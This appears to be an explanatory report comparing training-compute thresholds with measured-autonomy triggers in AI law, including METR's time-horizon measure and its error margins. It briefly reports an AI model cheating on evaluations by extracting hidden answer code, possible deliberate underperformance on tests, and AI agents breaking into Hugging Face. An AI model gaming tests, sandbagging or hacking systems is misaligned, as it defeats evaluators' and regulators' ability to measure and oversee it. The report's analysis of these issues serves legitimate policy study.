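# Legal duties triggered by measured AI autonomy instead of training compute

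## Legal triggers for AI duties: compute, capability and autonomy

Legislators have mostly aimed laws on advanced artificial intelligence at a small group of general-purpose models, the ones most likely to help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, or to escape human control. Each law therefore needs a rule for telling those models from the thousands of others. Since 2023 the usual rule has been based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A competing idea is to base the rule on what a system has shown it can do on its own, such as finishing long tasks, copying itself to new computers, acquiring money or computing power, or speeding up AI research.

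Such a law has a trigger, which is the fact that brings a duty into force, and the duty itself, which is what the developer must then do. Under the European Union's AI Act, training a model with more than 10^25 operations is a trigger. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattack. Legislators could change either the trigger or the duties without changing the other. Much of the dispute over thresholds is about whether the trigger suits the duties, since a crude trigger may be acceptable for a requirement to file a form but not for a ban.

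### Five kinds of trigger

The trigger in the EU example is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Size can also be a trigger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the fullest defence of compute as a legal measure, cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks of their services. California's law on frontier AI similarly uses a developer's yearly revenue as a measure of size.

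A test result can also serve as a legal trigger. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber ability and use it to identify "covered frontier models", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. A trigger based on measured autonomy would work the same way, with a model's test score determining whether legal duties apply.

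Some duties apply only after an event. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* values this reporting because it can alert regulators to dangers they did not know to look for. Finally, duties can depend on how a maker describes its product. Under road vehicle rules, a manufacturer declares the level of driving automation for which it designed a car, and obligations follow from the declared level.

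A regulator can learn of some of these triggers much earlier than others. A developer knows its compute budget before training starts, but it can't test a model until a version of it exists. It learns how many users it has only after release, and an incident trigger applies only after harm or a near miss has occurred.

### Counting the operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one elementary calculation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. In an example from Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres in the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9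 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25.

For the standard kind of language model there is a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting a token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working back from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four more.

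In guidelines for companies that must estimate their own training compute, the European Commission (2025) applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The result is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The formula fits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so their developers have to enter the number of active parameters instead of the total.

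A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. One model in the guidelines took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. Assuming the chips ran at half their peak, the Commission calculates about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. The American and European thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so an error of 30% matters only for a model close to one of them.

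The hardest part of measuring training compute is deciding what to include. The Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. The Commission excludes failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. When they wrote in 2024, later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model, so excluding it made little difference. The choice matters more now. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI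 policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, the compute developers use to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025 and could soon make up most of the total. The same model could then be above or below a legal threshold depending on which compute is counted.

### How 10^26 and 10^25 became legal figures

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe AI on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its capability, meaning high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

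The government had no settled test for such abilities, and the same order told its standards agency, NIST, to begin work on guidance and benchmarks. The drafters therefore left the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting. "Until such technical conditions are defined", the threshold would be 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The best-known compute threshold in American policy thus began as a stopgap for a capability trigger. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the results of adversarial testing. The listed subjects for testing included "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", so the government was already asking about autonomy. The Commerce Department had proposed a reporting rule but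 not finalized it when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

European negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations a few weeks after Biden signed his executive order on AI. Their political agreement of 8 December 2023 created a category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the agreement drew on proposals from the Commission and the Spanish presidency of the Council. The Commission justified the threshold more by uncertainty than by evidence of danger, explaining that the capabilities of models above it "are not yet well enough understood" and could pose systemic risks. Cohere, an AI developer critical of compute thresholds, quotes this explanation in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) and notes that the threshold roughly matched the training compute of the most advanced models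 at the time.

Both governments set their thresholds near the compute of the same few models, with the American threshold just above them and the EU threshold just below. The American threshold of 10^26 operations was about five times the estimated compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, so the duty would apply to the next generation of models. The EU threshold covered GPT-4 but few other models. Writing the day after the deal, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) listed only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others above the EU threshold, which he thought was too high.

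The EU AI Act's training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP no longer captures only a few models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold, and experts and EU governments have urged it to do so. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change as of April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

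### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler base their defence of compute thresholds on a chain of correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in a regular pattern that researchers describe with "scaling laws". Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, because the model can do more harm if misused and because more people come to rely on it.

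Some proponents of compute thresholds admit that other measures track risk more closely, but they favor compute because it is convenient. A developer planning a training run that will cost millions of dollars calculates the compute in advance, so a regulator can require precautions, such as protecting the weights against theft, while training is still under way. The calculation takes little effort, and outsiders can check it because the company that rents out the chips knows how long they ran and does not need to see the training data or the model's design. A developer also cannot easily cheat by using less compute, because with a given training method less compute produces a weaker model. Deliberately lowering a benchmark score may be much easier.

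Training compute also reflects how much a developer spends. A 2024 estimate put the cost of chip rental at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so thresholds at these levels exclude most universities and start-ups. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* uses this point to argue against relying on direct capability tests. Without a cheap way to choose which models to test, it argues, every new model would need an expensive evaluation, and only the largest companies could afford to comply.

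All this supports a limited use of training compute. Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy for risk", because none of the three links in their chain is perfect, and they want it to serve only as an initial filter. A compute threshold would identify the models that a developer must report and examine, and perhaps secure as a precaution. Evaluations of the model's capabilities would then determine what further safeguards the developer must adopt and whether it may drop the precautions. In general, they argue that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and more reversible duties.

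But a compute screen has to select the right models, and the case that it does has weakened since Heim and Koessler wrote. They expected any loosening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train.

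### The case for autonomy

The argument for using autonomy as a trigger starts from the feared harm. If the fear is that an AI system will copy itself beyond its developer's reach, or carry out a cyberattack from start to finish without human direction, the natural thing to measure is whether it can. Such a test does not measure risk, which also depends on safeguards, who has access and how well prepared the targets are. But it avoids two of the three correlations needed to infer risk from compute.

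Measuring autonomy also captures abilities that training compute leaves out. Developers now sell models inside a scaffold, software that lets the model plan, use tools and act over many steps. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, which makes the underlying model far better at programming by connecting it to external tools and databases. The scaffold adds nothing to the model's training compute. Epoch AI describes this as a gap between structure (the compute that went into the model) and function (what the model can do with the tools it has).

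Computation at run time can also raise a model's capability. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute gave the same models increasingly large token budgets for each task. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could complete cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes, with an 80% chance of success. With 50 million tokens, the figure rose to about four hours. No model completed the institute's simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on fewer than 30 million tokens. A law based only on training compute would treat the model the same at either budget. Researchers who favour hard ceilings on training compute share this worry, and MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* discusses the concern that developers could get round such ceilings by finding capability elsewhere.

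The same experiment exposes a weakness in the alternative, because if the score depends on the token budget, whoever sets the budget strongly influences which developers bear the duty. A score that is still rising when the tokens run out is also only a lower bound on the model's ability. Heim and Koessler list further objections to capability tests in general. Proving that a model lacks an ability is very hard, small changes in a prompt's wording can shift the result, and a developer or even the model itself may deliberately lower the score. Regulators may also lack the expertise to check the tests.

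The most basic objection to basing legal duties on measured autonomy is that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. How much this matters depends on the duty. A rule that weights must be secure against theft during training must apply before there is a test score, and there is no obvious alternative to compute as the trigger. A rule about whether a company may release a system, or let it run unsupervised inside the company, can wait until the system has been tested.

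### Ability, permission and the surrounding software

A statute needs to distinguish two meanings of "autonomy". Autonomous capability is what a system can accomplish without human help, whether or not anyone lets it. Granted autonomy is how much it may do without a person's approval. An agent that can do a day's programming unaided has high autonomous capability but little granted autonomy if its owner must approve each command. A simple script authorized to make payments from a bank account has little autonomous capability but a lot of granted autonomy.

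Capability and granted autonomy call for different evidence and suggest placing duties on different people. A developer can test capability before release, but whoever deploys the system largely decides how much autonomy it has and can change that in an afternoon by altering a setting. A company can track both. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed separate measures for how much AI research AI itself performs and for how well people oversee the actions of its agents. A high level of AI-performed research is more worrying when oversight is poor, but neither measure can replace the other.

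A legal test for autonomy has to distinguish between a model and a system. Heim and Koessler use "model" for the trained weights and source code and "system" for everything beyond them, though they note that there is no agreed boundary between the two. The system is usually the model together with its tools, instructions, memory and scaffold. Training compute is a property of the model, but observed autonomy is a property of the system, which may have been built by a different company. If a small firm buys access to a model and wraps it in software that lets it work unattended for a week, a law has to settle whether the firm has crossed the threshold or the original developer should have foreseen it. The law could require the developer to test its model inside the best scaffold available. Heim and Koessler lean towards this approach. They want evaluators to apply fine-tuning and other enhancements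 to draw out the full ability of the model that people will eventually use.

### Four questions for any trigger

How a legal trigger works depends on what it measures, who measures it, how large the measurement error is, and what duty follows.

The EU's compute threshold is fairly clearly defined. It measures cumulative training operations, which developers estimate themselves with a 30% tolerance, and the duties begin with notification. The weakness is the reliance on developers' own estimates. A study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, treats verifying training runs, both declared and undeclared, as a separate challenge.

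The threshold in Trump's 2026 order is based on cyber ability, which is closer to the harm. The National Security Agency, rather than the developer, formally determines which models qualify, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot judge its error. Developers of models that meet the threshold have no obligations under the order. They are only asked to give the government up to 30 days with the model before other trusted partners receive it.

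## Capable models trained below the compute threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish each said that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. McCandlish, posting on X, added that many of them had taken considerably less. California and New York both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so some of the best models in the world fall outside the definition.

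Kaplan attributes this to rapid improvement in algorithms, which has made the total compute of a training run a poor guide to what the model can do. He also predicted, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 in a single run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

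McCandlish argued that a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models, and that policy should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said reliance on that threshold left the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports only that California found the incident fell short of its law's reporting threshold. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

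McCandlish clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. So Anthropic did not get below 10^26 by leaving out the later stages. But it did not name the models, and because it said only "most", the strongest ones could be above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above it, probably along with Opus 5.5, and puts several earlier Opus models below. The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic's strongest model in November 2026 was an internal one, which scored 186.3 on the company's composite index of ability, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model.

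Nesov's revised guess about the earlier Opus models shows how far off an outsider's estimate can be. He first assumed that each model had about 650 billion active parameters and was trained on 120 tokens per parameter. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, that comes to 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure he lowered his guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Both sets of assumptions were compatible with what he knew about the cost of running the models, but the resulting estimates fall on opposite sides of the American threshold.

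### How ability comes apart from training compute

Better training methods and better data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, but many of these improvements help mainly in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. In its example, the design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A small developer that copies a large one's methods may therefore get only part of the benefit.

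A model below the compute threshold can gain further capability through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gives it much of the large model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, mentions related techniques such as pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, and quantization, which stores its parameters with less precision. New York's law on frontier AI originally covered distilled models, but legislators removed that provision in March 2026. The European Commission's guidelines leave out the training of the larger parent model.

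Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, adds ability that pretraining, the first stage of training, does not predict. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, at 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than the reasoning model o3, yet it scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so a complete count would reflect some of the difference. But a single total counts all operations equally, and an operation spent on reinforcement learning may not add the same ability as one spent on pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on Epoch's own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

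The count excludes computation at run time, although this greatly improved the results in the UK institute's cyber experiment. According to *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), extra run-time computation helps with some methods only up to the largest amount the model used on any one task during training, but some recent models keep improving well past that amount. A customer who can pay for more computation may therefore get abilities that the developer never saw when it tested the model at its training budget.

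### What a tenfold cut buys

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a single numerical scale so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. Their estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. An ability that takes C operations to reach today would then take C/6 in a year's time and C/6^t after t years. If a legislature lowers its threshold tenfold, efficiency gains cancel the change once 6^t reaches 10:

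t = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 2.303 / 1.792 ≈ 1.29 years

Suppose 10^26 was the right threshold in June 2026, when Anthropic began to recommend 10^25. The lower number would then be right about 15 months later, in September 2027, and too high after that.

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, it falls 216-fold in three years. An ability that took 10^26 operations when President Biden signed his order in October 2023 would then take about 5 × 10^23 in October 2026, roughly a twentieth of the EU threshold. This probably overstates the drop, because a training run that small would miss the improvements that work only at scale.

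The rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that nearly all the evidence points to the compute needed for a given ability falling several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. A forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues that the rate is far higher for developers catching up with an ability that another developer has already reached. Their task is easier because they can distil from the leader's models. Catching up is also the relevant case for a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger. Lowering the threshold tenfold would offset 25 months of progress if efficiency tripled every year, 12 months if it rose tenfold and about seven months if it rose sixtyfold. Even at the slowest of these rates,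 a legislature would have to revise the threshold about every two years.

### Too many models as well as too few

A fixed threshold also covers too many models. Developers spend more on training every year, so more models cross the threshold, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Kumar and Manning used estimates that two publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations as of April 2025. They forecast between 45 and 148 such models by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

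Anthropic's disclosure gives some reason to think these forecasts are too high. Kumar and Manning started from the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that developers would spend 40% of it on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They then divided this training compute between large and small runs in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. But Kaplan says Anthropic needs its compute for experiments and synthetic data, and can reach the frontier with fairly modest runs. If other developers work the same way, fewer models will cross 10^26 than those proportions imply. One company's practice is weak evidence about an industry, however, and Anthropic thinks it is unusually efficient. The forecasts are also biased downward, because they rely on a database of notable models that misses many smaller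 ones.

The forecast will be difficult to check because laboratories keep their training compute secret, and McCandlish says that outsiders have overestimated Anthropic's. A lower count would do little to reassure a regulator if the missing models were among the most capable. By 2028, a law with a threshold of 10^26 could cover dozens of models that have become ordinary but exclude one at the frontier.

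### What counts as training

The accounting disputes go beyond whether to count training after the first stage. Epoch AI points out that rules often leave out the compute spent on synthetic data, distillation and reward models, the separate networks that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. McCandlish's clarification settles whether Anthropic's figures include later training, but not whether a smaller model's figure includes the compute used to train a larger model it learned from. Nesov suspects that one of the 2026 Opus models owes some of its ability to distillation from Mythos. If so, its total depends heavily on whether Anthropic included a share of the compute used to train Mythos.

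Successive versions of a model raise a similar problem. Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI now make some new models by continuing to pre-train old ones. If the compute count reset with each release, a developer could stay below any threshold by training in short stages. A cumulative count avoids this, but a minor update to a model just below the threshold could trigger the full set of duties.

Estimates of training compute also depend on the number format. California's definition counts both integer and floating-point operations, and developers can train with 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones. Chips usually perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Rubin, a recent generation of Nvidia chips. An inspector who knows which chips a company rented and for how long, but not which format it used, can therefore be wrong about the total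 by a factor of two to four. This weakens the argument that a cloud provider's records are enough to check a developer's figure.

### Remedies that keep a simple trigger

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 is the easiest remedy, and it would cover many of the models that Anthropic's disclosure concerns. It would also roughly double the number of models covered by the end of 2028, from a median of 81 to 165 in Kumar and Manning's forecast. That increase may be tolerable where the law has a second condition. California, for example, reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, so they would not apply to a university that crossed the lower threshold. But a lower threshold would still not account for distillation or run-time compute. It is also unclear how many models would fall below it, since McCandlish said that many Claude models used considerably less than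 10^26 but not how much less.

Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that moves with the industry and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. In their median forecast, it would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a range of 6 to 35, so a regulator could plan its staff around it. This threshold suits a law meant to monitor the leaders, but it is poorly suited to a law about dangerous abilities because it rises with the largest run. Frontier training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the compute needed for a given ability has fallen about sixfold a year, so the ratio between them grows by a factor of 24 to 30 every year. One very large run could also release other companies from their duties. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pre-training run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5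 × 10^27 operations. The threshold would then be 1.5 × 10^26, above the training compute of most of the Claude models of 2026.

Legislators could instead add run-time compute to the count. The total across all users would be a poor measure because it mostly reflects popularity. A chatbot that answers a billion simple questions would exceed the limit long before a single agent that spends a week attacking a network. Compute per task would be a better measure, and a company that runs its own models can cap it and report the cap. The company can't enforce a cap after publishing the weights, because anyone with enough chips can then run the model for as long as they like. A per-task limit would also miss a capable distilled model that needs little compute for each task.

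The most thorough change would be to regulate the developer instead of the model. Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan made the case for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the contributor list of *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on California's law.) Under their approach, the law would cover a company based on its own characteristics, such as its annual spending on AI research and development, regardless of the compute used to train any one model. California's revenue condition only partly does this, because it applies on top of the 10^26 definition. A rich company that kept every training run below 10^26 would escape California's rules but not a trigger based on its research spending.

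Kaplan's account of where the compute goes and Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) both strengthen their case. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Doubling a company's research compute with the same labour then multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.45, an increase of about 37%. This can happen without any single training run getting larger, so a per-model compute threshold would not detect it.

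Company-wide measures also lead to accounting disputes. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to separate the compute a company uses to make its AI more capable from the compute it uses for safety work or for serving customers. They expect companies to relabel their activities to suit the definition, so they would rather count too much compute as capabilities work than too little. A trigger based on total research spending avoids most of these disputes, but it counts safety research toward the threshold.

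A threshold based on company spending misses small developers. A start-up that distils a capable model from someone else's, or fine-tunes one with published weights, may spend very little, and at a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency the cost of reaching any given ability keeps falling. Regulators also can't tell from a company's budget which of its models could work unattended for days or copy themselves to another computer, so a duty to secure or withhold a particular model still depends on a test of that model.

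## The task-length measure of autonomy and its margin of error

The best-known measure of AI autonomy that gives a single number is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes horizons for leading models. Its researchers Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to express AI ability in units of human work. A statute could adopt it in one line by placing duties on the developer of any system with a horizon above, say, ten hours. This threshold would track autonomous capability far more closely than a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations does, but the horizon estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

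### From timed tasks to a curve

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes and reanalyses the 228 tasks that made up METR's test for most of 2026. They are mostly problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores every answer. METR hires professionals and times them on the tasks, typically with about four attempts at each. It sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so two hours and eight hours give four hours, not the arithmetic mean of five. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid timings, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

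According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff then test the model by combining it with a scaffold, adjusting the resulting agent on a small set of practice tasks, and running it six times on every task in the main set, up to a limit on tokens and time. They review suspicious runs for cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

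Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures:

p = sigmoid(b(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the 50% horizon. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The slope b determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by the same factor, whether from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty.

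The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Those two points fix the slope b at ln 4 / ln(137/25), or about 0.81, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. The curve gives GPT-5 a 23% chance of success on a ten-hour task and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and the results would depend heavily on small choices in the analysis.

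A legislature would therefore have to pick a success rate as well as a number of hours. A business that wants to leave an agent alone with its accounts cares about success rates of 80% or more. For a cyberattack, even a 50% threshold may be too strict, since an attacker can often try again and needs to succeed only once. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 23% success rate would have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

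An agent's repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian find that all of an agent's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore means roughly that an agent is reliable at some two-hour tasks and consistently fails at others. A system whose horizon is well below a legal threshold could already be reliable at the particular long task that legislators had in mind.

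### The latest estimates

Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of the best models in early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes, and found that this frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A year later it was several times longer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours, barely above the central estimate for Opus 4.5, to 66 hours, well over a working week. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons also held for Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon would be a little over two hours.

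METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the frontier horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier version of the chart.

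A ten-hour threshold would therefore have covered almost no models in 2025 and would cover a growing number in 2027. It would still age less than a compute threshold, because ten hours of skilled programming means roughly the same thing each year and only the number of systems above the threshold changes. A legislature that considers the ability dangerous in itself would have no reason to raise the threshold just because many systems had crossed it.

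The growth rate is also much more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Such an error would not affect the trend, because it moves all the points together, but it would distort any comparison with a fixed number of hours, which a statute would require.

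### How models outran the task set

The horizon became hard to measure because agents got too good at the tasks. The tasks in the original calculation mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once an agent solves nearly all tasks of that length, the length at which it succeeds half the time falls in a range with few tasks, so a few successes or failures can change the estimate a lot. Cotra adds that the human times for the longest tasks are also the most likely to be guessed instead of measured.

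METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reports that the figures were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models succeeded at more of the tasks in the set. METR had just fixed a modelling mistake, and the fix cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. A system with a published horizon of 11 hours could therefore have dropped to 8.8 hours, below the threshold of a law that applies from ten hours, even though the system itself had not changed.

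Other possible corrections could lower or raise the estimates. Random error in the human times probably inflates the 50% horizons of the best models, according to 4o4-ai's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a summary of METR's March post. Correcting for it might lower them by about 30%, though the post does not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler's analysis counts the failed human attempts that METR's averages leave out, which raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The first correction would lower a 12-hour estimate to about 8.4 hours, and the second would raise it to between 15 and 18 hours.

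METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The next month, METR (2026) ran the task set on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and found that the horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes inflates the horizon, while deliberate underperformance would lower it.

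By September METR was also using a handful of much harder tests. METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 before release with five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It focused on whether the model would greatly accelerate AI research at Anthropic. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Their update added open-ended tasks and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

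Extending the task set in this way is slow and expensive. Timing four people on one 40-hour task takes 160 hours of skilled work, and 50 such tasks would take about four person-years. With a doubling time under four months, the frontier horizon would grow more than eightfold in one year. A law that relied on timed human work would require either a large, permanent programme of human baselines or the use of estimates. Greater precision has to come from more long tasks. Running the agent more often on the same tasks would not help much, because repeated runs so often agree.

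### A ten-hour line and an uncertain estimate

Suppose that a statute imposes duties on any system with a 50% horizon above 10 hours, and that a test puts one system at 8 hours with a 95% interval from 4 to 20. These numbers are invented, though the interval is a good deal narrower than the real one for Opus 4.6. Its top is five times its bottom, which in doublings is

log2(20/4) = log2 5 ≈ 2.3

At four months per doubling, 2.3 doublings take about nine months, so the test cannot distinguish this system from one nine months of frontier progress ahead of it. Anthropic could release three or four models in that time if each followed the last as quickly as Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5.

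The statute has to specify which number the regulator compares with the threshold. In the last column of this table, the interval always runs from half the estimate to two and a half times the estimate.

| Number that must exceed 10 hours | Result for the 8-hour system | Estimate at which the duty begins |
|---|---|---|
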